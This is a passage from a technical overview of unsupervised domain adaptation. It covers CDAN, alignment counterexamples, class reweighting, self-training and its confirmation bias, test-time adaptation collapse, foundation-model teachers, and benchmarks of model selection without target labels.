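Suppose an image has features (2, 1) and the label head gives it a 90% chance of being a pedestrian and a 10% chance of being a vehicle. The domain classifier receives each feature multiplied by each probability, which gives (1.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The first two numbers mostly describe images that the network classifies as pedestrians, so the domain classifier can detect differences in them between day and night, even when the features of all images together look similar. The list gets long with many classes, so CDAN shortens it by random projection if it exceeds 4,096 numbers.

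Because predictions for target images may be wrong, one variant of CDAN weights each image by 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With two classes, a fully confident prediction has weight 2 and a 50/50 prediction has weight 1.5. This reduces the influence of uncertain predictions but doesn't help with confident mistakes.

CDAN is still in use. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sounds recorded on different devices, and *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses it because aligning the overall features is not always enough when the data form several clusters.

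Its advantage depends on imperfect alignment. The same label head computes the predictions in both domains, so if the features had exactly the same distribution, the features multiplied by the predictions would too. The domain classifier then couldn't distinguish the domains, even if every night-time pedestrian had the features of a vehicle.

### Perfect alignment with the wrong classes

Partly because adaptation from MNIST to SVHN had failed, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) asked in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* whether aligned features and a low source error are enough. They answered with a counterexample in which each input is a single number x.

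Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −½ and label 1 above it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 from there on. A simple rule that answers 1 if x lies between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise, is right on every input in both domains. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier, MMD or CORAL loss can detect a difference.

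| Input | Domain | Correct label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Source | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | Target | 1 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | Source | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.75 | Target | 0 | 0.75 |

The two domains have opposite labels at every feature value, so any prediction is right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's source error and target error therefore always add up to 1, and a classifier with no errors on the source misclassifies every target example.

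The Ben-David bound still holds, because the mapping raised λ, the lowest combined error that any classifier can reach, from 0 to 1. (This λ is unrelated to the weight in DANN's objective.) The original problem satisfied covariate shift because no input occurs in both domains, but the feature extractor introduced a conditional shift.

A different mapping would have worked. If the feature extractor turned each target input x into 2 − x, the features would again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels would agree everywhere. Both mappings have zero source error and perfect alignment, so the training objective does not favor the right one.

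Ganin and colleagues chose settings without target labels by using a check that would also fail to detect this problem. They labeled the target data with the adapted classifier, trained a second classifier on those labels, and measured its error on the source data. With the harmful mapping, the first classifier reverses every target label. A second classifier that used the same mapping would reverse them back and score perfectly on the source data.

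Johansson and colleagues found a similar problem in choosing between features. Suppose pedestrians appear against dark backgrounds and vehicles against light ones in the source, and the backgrounds are swapped in the target. Half the images in each domain show pedestrians. Outline and background each identify the class perfectly in the source, and each has the same distribution in both domains. But in the target, a classifier that uses the outline is always right, while one that uses the background is always wrong.

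### When class proportions differ

These counterexamples depend on an unlucky choice of features. If the classes have different frequencies in the two domains, perfect alignment causes errors whichever features the network learns. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

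It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, which is why the logarithm has base 2. Let D_label be the divergence between the class proportions in the two domains and D_feature the divergence between the features. If D_label is at least as large as D_feature, then:

source error + target error ≥ ½(√D_label − √D_feature)²

Suppose pedestrians make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. The average proportions are 70% pedestrians and 30% non-pedestrians. The two sums in the formula are 0.126 and 0.168, so D_label is 0.147. With perfect alignment, D_feature is 0, and the source and target errors must add up to at least 7.3%.

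Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't always the tightest possible, and a direct argument gives a much higher one here. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier labels the same share r of images "pedestrian" in both. Its source error is then at least the gap between r and 50%, and its target error is at least the gap between r and 90%. These gaps add up to at least 40%, so a classifier with no source errors must be wrong on at least 40% of target images.

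The alignment objective is at fault, because it would penalize even a network that classifies every image correctly in both domains. With the same numbers, a domain classifier could guess "target" for every pedestrian and "source" for every vehicle, and it would be right for 90% of target images and 50% of source images, or 70% on average. DANN would treat this as poor alignment and change the network's features.

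In experiments with DANN on digits, Zhao and colleagues saw target accuracy rise within 10 iterations and then decline slowly while source accuracy kept improving. The decline could be ordinary overfitting to the source, but it was steeper when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source, which fits the theory better than it fits overfitting.

Johansson and colleagues tested the effect of class proportions by removing digit classes from the target one at a time. When source and target were both MNIST and no adaptation was needed, DANN became steadily less accurate. When the target was MNIST-M, DANN helped while the class proportions were similar but eventually did no better than the source-only baseline. They then kept DANN's features and trained a new label head on them with target labels. The new head did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target, so the features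 still contained the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the head trained on source labels applied the wrong rule to them.

### Reweighting the classes before aligning

If different class proportions cause the problem, a developer can correct them before aligning the features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this with the same class weights that correct for label shift. In the example, pedestrians get a weight of 90/50 = 1.8 and vehicles get 10/50 = 0.2. The weighted source then has the target's proportions, so aligning its features with the target's no longer forces any errors.

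The method estimates the weights much as Lipton and colleagues do, but repeats the estimate after each pass through the training data. It starts with equal weights and averages the old weights with each new estimate. It uses the resulting weights in the domain classifier's loss.

Ordinary label shift requires each class to look the same in both domains, which is false for synthetic and real photographs. *Generalized label shift* requires this only of the features Z:

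p_source(Z | Y = y) = p_target(Z | Y = y) for every class y

If this condition holds exactly, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the error rate on the source's worst class, which a developer can measure.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets and on versions without 70% of the source images in half of the classes. VisDA is a set of synthetic and real images of objects. The last column uses the true class proportions, which a developer would not have.

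| Dataset | Source only | DANN | DANN with estimated weights | DANN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, unbalanced source | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA, original | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, unbalanced source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |

Weighting recovered most of the accuracy DANN lost when the classes became unbalanced. It also improved CDAN by 5.0 points on the unbalanced digits and 5.6 on the unbalanced VisDA. All these figures use the best target accuracy reached at any point in training. A developer without target labels couldn't identify that point, so accuracy in practice would be lower.

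The method assumes that features satisfying the condition exist and that training finds them. Matching the weighted features is enough if each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same in both domains. Checking this requires target labels. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the classes are evenly split in both domains, so the estimated weights are all 1, and the method would still allow the harmful mapping that reverses every target label.

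### Features with a stable relation to the label

With labelled data from several source domains, a developer can look for features that behave the same way in all of them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, study *conditionally invariant components*, features whose distribution within each class is the same in every source domain and in the target. This is the condition in generalized label shift, but the method uses labels to look for such features. An existing algorithm, the *conditional invariant penalty*, minimises:

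average source loss + λ × average over classes of D(features in domain m, features in domain m′)

D is a distance, such as MMD, between images of the same class in each pair of source domains. If pedestrians have dark backgrounds in one source city and light ones in another, the penalty discourages the network from using the background. The algorithm needs no target data.

Wu and colleagues call the background in such a case a *label-flipping feature*, because its correlation with the class has opposite signs in the source and the target. They use the stable features to correct for changes in class proportions and to detect when another method has failed. Suppose a classifier based on stable features is wrong on 10% of target images and disagrees with DANN on 60% of them. DANN must be wrong on at least 50%. The developer can count disagreements without target labels, and can estimate the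 10% from the classifier's error rate on each class in the source and the estimated class proportions in the target.

Wu and colleagues' JointDIP algorithm also uses the stable features to guide alignment, by aligning the learned features jointly with them. In Johansson and colleagues' example, the background alone has the same distribution in both domains, but the combination of background and outline doesn't, because upright outlines go with dark backgrounds in the source and light ones in the target. If the outline is known to be stable, joint alignment therefore penalizes learned features that rely on the background. Wu and colleagues prove, for a specific model of how labels produce inputs, that joint alignment makes label-flipping less likely.

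This approach needs several labelled source domains that differ in the right ways. Requiring features to be stable across all of them can discard some that would help in the target, so classifiers built only on stable features are often not the most accurate. Stability across the sources also doesn't guarantee stability in the target. If all the source cities supplied only daytime images, the colour of a cyclist's jacket might look stable in all of them but be useless at night.

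## Adapting from the model's own predictions and from auxiliary tasks

Feature alignment can match the wrong classes because the target images have no labels. Two other approaches train the network on substitute labels for those images. *Self-training* uses the model's own predictions as labels, while self-supervised adaptation adds an extra task whose labels a program can generate.

### Self-training and its relatives

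For the road camera, self-training works like this:

1. The developer trains a model on labelled day images.
2. The model predicts a class for every unlabelled night image, with a probability that serves as its confidence.
3. The program keeps the predictions above a threshold, such as 90%, and treats them as correct. These are the *pseudo-labels*.
4. The developer retrains the model on the pseudo-labelled night images, often together with the day images.
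5. The new model goes through steps 2 to 4 again, usually several times.

If the model is right about most of the clear night images, it can learn from them what pedestrians look like at night, and then recognise some pedestrians it was unsure about.

*Entropy minimization* has a similar effect without explicit pseudo-labels. The entropy of a prediction is H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, H is 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction, 0.33 for 90/10 and 0 for complete certainty. Lowering the entropy on target images pushes each prediction towards the class that already has the highest probability.

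*Teacher–student averaging* makes the pseudo-labels steadier. A teacher network produces them and a student network trains on them. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use this rule:

teacher ← 0.99 × teacher + 0.01 × student

The teacher is then roughly an average of the last hundred students, so one bad batch has little effect on the pseudo-labels, but an error that every student makes will remain.

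### How confident errors spread

Suppose the road camera's model associates bright patches with vehicles, and the camera records 1,000 night images.

| Night images | Number | First prediction | Confidence | Pseudo-label | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with headlights | 400 | Vehicle | 97% | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Pedestrians in dark clothes | 400 | Pedestrian | 95% | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
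| Pedestrians in reflective jackets | 60 | Vehicle (wrong) | 93% | Vehicle (wrong) | Vehicle (wrong) |
| Pedestrians with small reflective strips | 140 | Pedestrian | 60% | None | Vehicle (wrong) |

With a 90% threshold, 860 images get pseudo-labels, and 93% of these are right. But all 460 pseudo-labelled images with bright patches are labelled "vehicle". The retrained model learns to label any image with bright patches "vehicle", so it misclassifies the 140 pedestrians with reflective strips, which it classified correctly before retraining. Its error rate rises from 6% to 20%.

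If the new model is 98% confident in every prediction, average confidence has risen from 91% to 98% while accuracy has fallen from 94% to 80%. In the next round, every prediction passes the threshold, and 200 pseudo-labels are wrong. Cheon and colleagues call this kind of reinforcement *confirmation bias*. Raising the threshold to 94% at the start would remove the 60 wrong labels, but every remaining image with bright patches would still show a vehicle, so the model could learn the same rule.

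Self-training can do harm even when the domain doesn't change. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that one round can double a classifier's loss on the distribution it was trained for.

### Following a gradual shift

Kumar and colleagues mainly studied gradual shifts, such as the change from day to night. *Gradual self-training* adapts the model to each stage in turn, using pseudo-labels from the previous stage's model. Suppose a single reading separates vehicles from pedestrians, and the readings for both rise by 0.8 at each stage.

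| Time | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cut-off for pseudo-labels | Cut-off after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | −1 | 1 | (true labels) | 0 |
| Early dusk | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Late dusk | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Night | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Each shift (0.8) is smaller than the *margin* (1), the distance between the cut-off and the nearest examples, so at each stage the old cut-off still separates the classes and every pseudo-label is correct. Retraining then moves the cut-off back to the midpoint between the classes. If the developer skipped the two dusk stages, the daytime cut-off of 0 would label everything at night a pedestrian, and self-training would have no vehicle labels to learn from.

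In practice, the starting classifier makes some errors and data are limited. Let α₀ be its loss in the source domain, on a scale from 0 to 1, ρ the furthest that any example moves in one step, 1/R the margin and n the number of unlabelled examples at each stage. After T steps, with high probability:

loss ≤ β^(T+1) × (α₀ + C/√n), where β = 2/(1 − ρR)

C depends on the size of the inputs, the margin and, slightly, on T. The bound assumes that class proportions stay fixed, that each shift is smaller than the margin, and that some linear classifier does well at every stage. If each shift is half the margin, β is 4, and with unlimited data and a starting loss of 0.1%, the bound is 26% after three steps and above 100% after four. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially, up to 50%.

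Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which the errors add up instead of multiplying:

target error ≤ source error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. The O and Õ omit constants and, in the last term, logarithmic factors. Each extra step adds sampling error but also supplies more data, which implies that there is an optimal number of steps. Their experiments supported this, but a developer can't calculate that number from the formula because it omits the constants.

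Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on artificial data, on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and on *Portraits*, a set of American high-school yearbook photographs labelled by gender. For Portraits, the labelled photographs began in 1905, the target photographs came from around 1970, and 14,000 unlabelled ones covered the years between.

| Method | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
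|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target alone | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Pooling all the unlabelled digits gave only 38.0%, so the order of the data mattered as well as its variety.

The intermediate data must also include examples that lie between the two domains. In another test, the share of fully rotated digits mixed with unrotated ones grew gradually from stage to stage, but no digit had an intermediate angle. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate stages.

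Accuracy depended heavily on rounding the model's predictions to definite classes and on regularization (techniques that usually prevent overfitting). A model that trains on its own probabilities has nothing to learn, because its predictions already match them, so rounding is needed to give it a new target. But without regularization, the model can match the rounded labels by making its scores more extreme while still predicting the same classes. On rotated digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 44.1% with unrounded labels and to 45.8% without regularization. More data did not make up for the lack of regularization, although in ordinary training regularization matters less as data increase.

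### An extra task for both domains

A network can also learn Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation task from unlabelled target images. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, used this to turn multi-task learning into an adaptation method. The network minimises:

L₀(source) + Σₖ Lₖ(source and target)

L₀ is the main task's loss on labelled source images, and each Lₖ is a self-supervised task's loss on images from both domains. The three self-supervised tasks were to identify an image's rotation, whether it was upside down, and which part of the image a patch came from. Each head was a single linear layer, so if one rotation head has to work for both day and night images, the features that indicate "upright" should be similar in both.

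The extra task must not depend on features that differ between the domains. Restoring an image's colours, for example, requires features for brightness, which differs between day and night. Sun and colleagues found that such tasks gave little benefit or did harm. Using only target images for the extra task also barely helped. The table gives accuracy with the rotation task. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, is a set of object photographs.

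| Source and target | Source only | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 44.9% | 98.9% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 30.5% | 61.3% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 92.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 65.6% |

Using all three tasks raised the last figure to 74.0%. The method doubled accuracy from MNIST to SVHN, where DANN had failed, but lowered it from SVHN to MNIST. SVHN images often include parts of neighbouring house numbers, and the rotation head could use these instead of the central digit, so it encouraged features that were of little use for classifying digits. Like adversarial alignment, the method is not guaranteed to work, because a network could solve the extra task with separate features for each domain.

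*Test-time training*, which Yu Sun and others also proposed in 2019, applies the same idea when only a test input is available. The developer first trains the main and extra tasks together on source images. When the camera records a night image, the program makes rotated copies, updates the shared layers to lower the rotation loss on them, then classifies the original. One image can be enough because the program knows how far it rotated each copy.

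### Adapting without source data

Test-time training requires a developer to plan for adaptation when first training the model. Often the developer has only a finished model, for example because a hospital can share its model but not its patients' scans. *Source-free adaptation* starts from such a model and a collection of unlabelled target data.

A common objective for it is *information maximization*:

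H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first part rewards variety in the predicted classes, and the second rewards confident predictions, as entropy minimization does. If the model confidently labels every image "vehicle", both parts and the score are 0. If it confidently labels half the images "vehicle" and half "pedestrian", the score is 0.69. This discourages the model from putting everything in one class, but it also favours equal proportions. If 95% of the objects at night are vehicles, perfect predictions score only 0.20, so the objective encourages the model to relabel some vehicles as pedestrians.

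*Fully test-time adaptation* also starts from a finished model, but adapts it while it is in use. The best-known method is TENT, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It changes only a network's normalization layers, which rescale each feature x in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

An ordinary network keeps the mean μ and standard deviation σ from its training data. TENT recalculates them from each batch of test images, so a uniform darkening of the features, for example, largely cancels out. It then adjusts γ and β, which are less than 1% of the network's weights, to lower the average entropy of the predictions. By default, each update to γ and β affects only later batches.

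Wang and colleagues compared TENT with other methods on corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table shows average error at the highest corruption severity.

| Method | Needs beyond the model and test images | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| DANN | Labelled source images | 18.3% | 38.9% |
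| Self-supervised tasks on both domains | Labelled source images | 16.7% | 47.0% |
| Test-time training | Special training on the source | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| New μ and σ only | Nothing | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | Nothing | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| TENT | Nothing | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of TENT's improvement comes from recalculating μ and σ, which involves no learning from predictions. This correction suits corruptions such as noise and blur because they affect a whole image in much the same way. TENT also pushes predictions towards the class they already favour, which is harmful when most of those predictions are wrong. On the harder shift from MNIST to SVHN, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while training with self-supervised tasks on both domains lowered it to 38.7%.

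### When adaptation during use collapses

The entropy of a batch is also zero if the model confidently assigns every image to the same class. Three conditions make this collapse more likely.

**Small batches** give poor estimates of μ and σ. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested ROID, an existing method, on a stream of changing corruptions. ROID's accuracy was 16.9% with four images per batch and 0.1% with two. The paper's own method, which adds resets, reached 25.6% and 6.5%. With one image at a time, all methods designed for continual change performed close to random guessing, so the paper suggests storing images until there are enough to adapt on. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends batches of at least 16 to 32.

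**A skewed mix of classes** biases the estimates even when batches are large. If the road camera records only vehicles during a traffic jam, μ and σ reflect the vehicles rather than the nighttime conditions.

**Continual change** lets errors from one condition carry over to the next, where the model learns from them again.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) combined these conditions in *The Batch Size Can Be One*. They used 15 severe corruptions of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and updated the model after every image. Some runs restored the original model before each corruption, and others never restored it. EATA and SAR are successors to TENT that skip unreliable predictions, and OriTTA is Hwang and colleagues' own method.

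| Method | Restored, classes mixed | Restored, one class at a time | Never restored, classes mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% |

EATA fell to 7.6% when classes arrived one at a time and the model was never restored. The network in these tests normalizes each image separately, so poor batch statistics can't explain the failures. Learning repeatedly from wrong predictions was enough to cause them. The type of network also matters, since TENT still scored 47.9% with a vision transformer that was never restored.

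Collapse can also depend on chance. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times with different random orders, three recent entropy-based methods fell below 5% accuracy in 33, 62 and 66 of the runs, so a developer who tried such a method only once might not see the problem.

OriTTA never collapsed in those runs. It calculates a fixed target point for each class from the original classifier and learns only from images whose features are already near one of these points. It also stores one image per predicted class and restores the original model if more than a quarter of the stored images end up in a single class.

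Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, got much better results from TENT with batches of 200. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 13.3 points across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, compared with 12.2 points from updating μ and σ alone. TENT did worse than no adaptation in six combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness or fog where the original model was already accurate. The reported losses were about one point.

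Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran TENT through 256 batches of changing corruptions without restoring the model, and found no collapse. Their model received 256 updates, whereas Hwang and colleagues' model received 50,000 for each corruption, so the two studies are compatible. TENT is useful with large, mixed batches over a short period, but neither study shows that it is safe to leave running for months. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), most tests use artificial corruptions and at most tens of shifts, while a deployed system could face hundreds or thousands.

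### Large pretrained models as teachers

Self-training is limited by the source model's mistakes, so recent methods also take pseudo-labels from *foundation models*, which are large models pretrained on broad data. *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents CoMA, which uses both CLIP, a model that matches images with short texts, and InstructBLIP, a model that describes images in words.

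CoMA first trains a copy of the source model to imitate InstructBLIP's labels, because InstructBLIP does not output class probabilities. It then adapts CLIP and this copy to the task while keeping their predictions from becoming redundant. If the two agree on an image's class, CoMA uses that class as the pseudo-label for the model being adapted; otherwise, it uses a form of information maximization.

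Lee and colleagues tested it on Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, and on VisDA.

| Model | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.6% | 47.1% |
| SHOT, a source-free method from 2020 | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| CLIP alone | 79.1% | 87.1% |
| InstructBLIP alone | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| CoMA | 90.7% | 92.5% |

Each teacher beats SHOT without any adaptation. On Office-Home, replacing the source model with InstructBLIP would give 25.6 of CoMA's 31.1 points of improvement. The source-only baseline is therefore too easy a test for methods of this kind, which should also beat their own teachers. CoMA beats InstructBLIP by 5.5 points on Office-Home.

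A teacher can also make a good model worse. In Office-31, a smaller set of office objects, the source model trained on webcam pictures correctly classified 98.4% of pictures from a better camera. CoMA lowered this to 96.0%, while SHOT raised it to 99.9%. *A Tale of Two Experts* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the source model more influence. Its method starts from images on which the source model and a vision–language model agree, then trains each model to match the other's predictions.

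Cheon and colleagues apply foundation models to labelling every pixel of a street scene. The training labels come from computer-generated images, and the target domain is real images from Cityscapes. They add two models to the teacher–student method. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects without naming them. If all the teacher's confident pixels inside an outline have the same class, every pixel in the outline gets that class, so the student can also learn from pixels where the teacher's confidence was low. DINOv3, a general image model, supplies an average feature vector for each class, and training pulls the student's features towards these fixed averages.

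The usual measure is *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true label assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes. With source images from the video game GTA, the method scored 77.4, which is 1.3 points more than COPT, the best earlier method in the comparison. With source images from SYNTHIA, another artificial dataset, it scored 68.8, a gain of 1.4 points. Both scores were 1.5 points higher than those published for MIC, the method it extends.

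The foundation models helped less when the starting method was better. In Cheon and colleagues' own runs, adding the models raised an older method's score of 55.9 by 2.8 points and MIC's score of 75.2 by 2.2 points. Self-training also remains vulnerable to the teacher's confident mistakes, because SAM supplies the outline of an object but the teacher supplies its class. If the teacher confidently labels parts of a pedestrian's reflective jacket "vehicle" and is unsure about the rest, the whole pedestrian is labeled "vehicle" in the student's training data.

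## How well unsupervised adaptation does in fair tests

Without target labels, a developer can't directly measure how well an adapted model works in the new domain. This makes it hard to choose an adaptation method, its settings (such as the weight on alignment in DANN) and the best *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training. In ordinary machine learning, the developer would compare the candidates on labelled examples held back from training, but here those examples come from the wrong domain.

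For the road camera, someone could label a few hundred night images. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) argue in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that a developer who has such labels should also train on them, which would make the problem no longer unsupervised.

### Substitutes for target accuracy

The simplest substitute is accuracy on held-out source images. A model that can no longer classify day images will probably do badly on night images too, but good accuracy on day images is only weak evidence that it will do well at night.

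Another option is the information-maximization score, which is higher when a model's predictions on target images are confident and spread evenly across classes. When vehicles outnumber pedestrians, a model that confidently mislabels some vehicles as pedestrians can therefore score higher than one that makes no mistakes.

A developer can also weight source images so that those resembling the target count more towards accuracy. *Deep embedded validation* (DEV) computes these importance weights from the network's features. It requires the two domains to overlap. Its formula divides by the variance of the weights, so nearly equal weights can produce an enormous score.

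Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation*, measured how much accuracy such choices lose. They trained CDAN and MCC (a method that discourages predictions split between classes) with nine weights on the adaptation loss. They then used each score to pick one of the nine models. The table shows how far the chosen model's accuracy fell below the best model's, averaged over 12 shifts in Office-Home.

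| Score used to choose | Points lost with CDAN | Points lost with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Confidence | 3.9 | 26.2 |
| Confidence and variety | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| All three combined | 0.3 | 0.5 |

As the weight on adaptation increased, the confidence scores kept rising, while target accuracy rose and then fell. Adding source accuracy to the score corrected this mismatch. But when Chen and colleagues trained models to maximise confidence and variety directly, even the combined score was higher for heavy weights that sharply reduced target accuracy.

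Source accuracy and confidence can also miss errors caused by too much alignment. With CDAN on VisDA, target accuracy came close to its peak in the first pass through the data, before the features were aligned. Later training pulled some target images towards the wrong class without reducing source accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a score that also checks whether an image and an altered copy get the same prediction. The score lost 0.7 points on Office-Home with CDAN, compared with 4.1 for DEV, but they had used the same dataset while designing it.

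### Comparing algorithms under equal conditions

Most published research has avoided the selection problem by using target labels. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 conference papers, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of the 35, the code chose models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six papers reported using a label-free method such as DEV, but the code for five of them used target labels.

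Musgrave and colleagues then reimplemented algorithms from 20 papers and tested them on 19 shifts, trying 100 random settings for each algorithm on each shift. The table shows some of the results when they used target labels to choose the best settings.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | MNIST to MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 81.3% | 62.6% | 57.7% |
| DANN | 86.7% | 65.7% | 93.8% |
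| CDAN | 85.3% | 66.0% | 88.1% |
| Entropy minimization | 85.8% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| MCC | 87.9% | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| MCC combined with DANN | 88.7% | 69.6% | 94.3% |

In tests by Musgrave and colleagues, the newer algorithms beat DANN by much less than their papers had reported. On the Office-Home shift with the largest lead, papers from 2021 reported an average lead of 20.3 points, while the tests found 7.9. On Office-31, the papers reported 15.7 points and the tests found 5.6. Even when Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to choose settings, seven of the 29 versions they tested did worse than the source-only baseline on Office-Home. All the algorithms used the same optimizer and batch size, so some might have done better with different ones.

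Inconsistent baselines are another reason to distrust comparisons between papers. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) took the original code for several methods, switched off the adaptation and trained on source data alone. The results should have matched, but they varied significantly. The code for MDD used a deeper classifier, for example, while CDAN's averaged its predictions over ten crops of each test image. When a method beats another paper's published score, the gain may therefore come from such details rather than from adaptation.

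Choosing models without target labels affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. On 11 of the shifts, Musgrave and colleagues discarded models with low source accuracy, then used label-free scores to choose among all remaining algorithms, settings and checkpoints. Models chosen by the confidence-and-variety score averaged 68.7% target accuracy and those chosen by DEV averaged 67.5%, while the best available models averaged about 82.5%. The loss of 14 to 15 points is roughly twice the largest lead over DANN. Unadapted models averaged 71.5% on the same shifts, though on different target images, so a developer who relied on either score might have done better not to adapt.

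*Soft neighbourhood density*, a score that is higher when a model's target features have many close neighbours, did far worse. A network that gives every image the same features therefore gets a high score. On all 11 shifts, the method chose a model no better than random guessing.

Selection is easier once the developer has chosen an algorithm. Using DEV to choose only the settings and checkpoint lost an average of 3.3 points for MCC, but 12.4 points for ATDOC, a pseudo-label method. The losses for many combinations also varied widely between shifts.

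### More scores and other kinds of data

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) tested 15 label-free scores on 21 image shifts, using separate target images for adaptation, selection and testing. The best score was the V-measure, which compares a model's predicted classes with the clusters in its features. Using it to choose settings for MCC, an adaptation method, gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 63.5% without adaptation and 72.4% with the best possible settings. Selection by V-measure therefore achieved about 70% of the available gain.

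Averaged over six algorithms, choosing models by V-measure gave results 3.6 points below the best choice, and choosing by plain source accuracy gave results 4.3 points below. With the worst score, the gap was 44 points. Most of the better scores worked best when computed on target images that the model had not adapted to.

The risks were greater without source data. On Office-Home, the source-free method NRC reached 62.7% with model selection by V-measure, but only 6.7% with selection by a related clustering score, even though the candidates included the unadapted model, which reached 56.5%.

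Adaptation during use gave mixed results. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, TENT reached about 84% accuracy when models were selected with most of the label-free scores, up from 71% without adaptation. On Office-Home, even the best settings for TENT gave 57.2%, compared with 57.0% without adaptation, and the models selected with each label-free score did worse than that. Ericsson and colleagues restored the original model after every batch, so a build-up of errors can't explain the failure.

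*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to text, tables and brain signals, with 51 shifts in total. It mainly tested *shallow* methods, which adjust fixed features instead of training a network. LinOT was the most consistent of these. It applies a linear transformation to the source features so that their mean and covariance match those of the target features.

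| Data | No adaptation | LinOT | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 59% | 82% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Mushroom records | 72% | 76% | 100% |
| Phishing websites | 91% | 91% | 97% |
| Brain signals | 55% | 61% | 64% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 64% | 96% |
| Office-31 | 65% | 66% | 89% |
| Office-Home | 56% | 57% | 80% |

More flexible methods produced larger gains and larger losses. One that matches individual source and target examples reached 97% accuracy on the newsgroup posts but lowered accuracy on brain signals from 55% to 52%. Deep methods did well on images, where MCC raised Office-Home accuracy from 58% to 66%. On the brain signals, which had only 288 recordings per person, DANN lowered accuracy from 54% to 41%.

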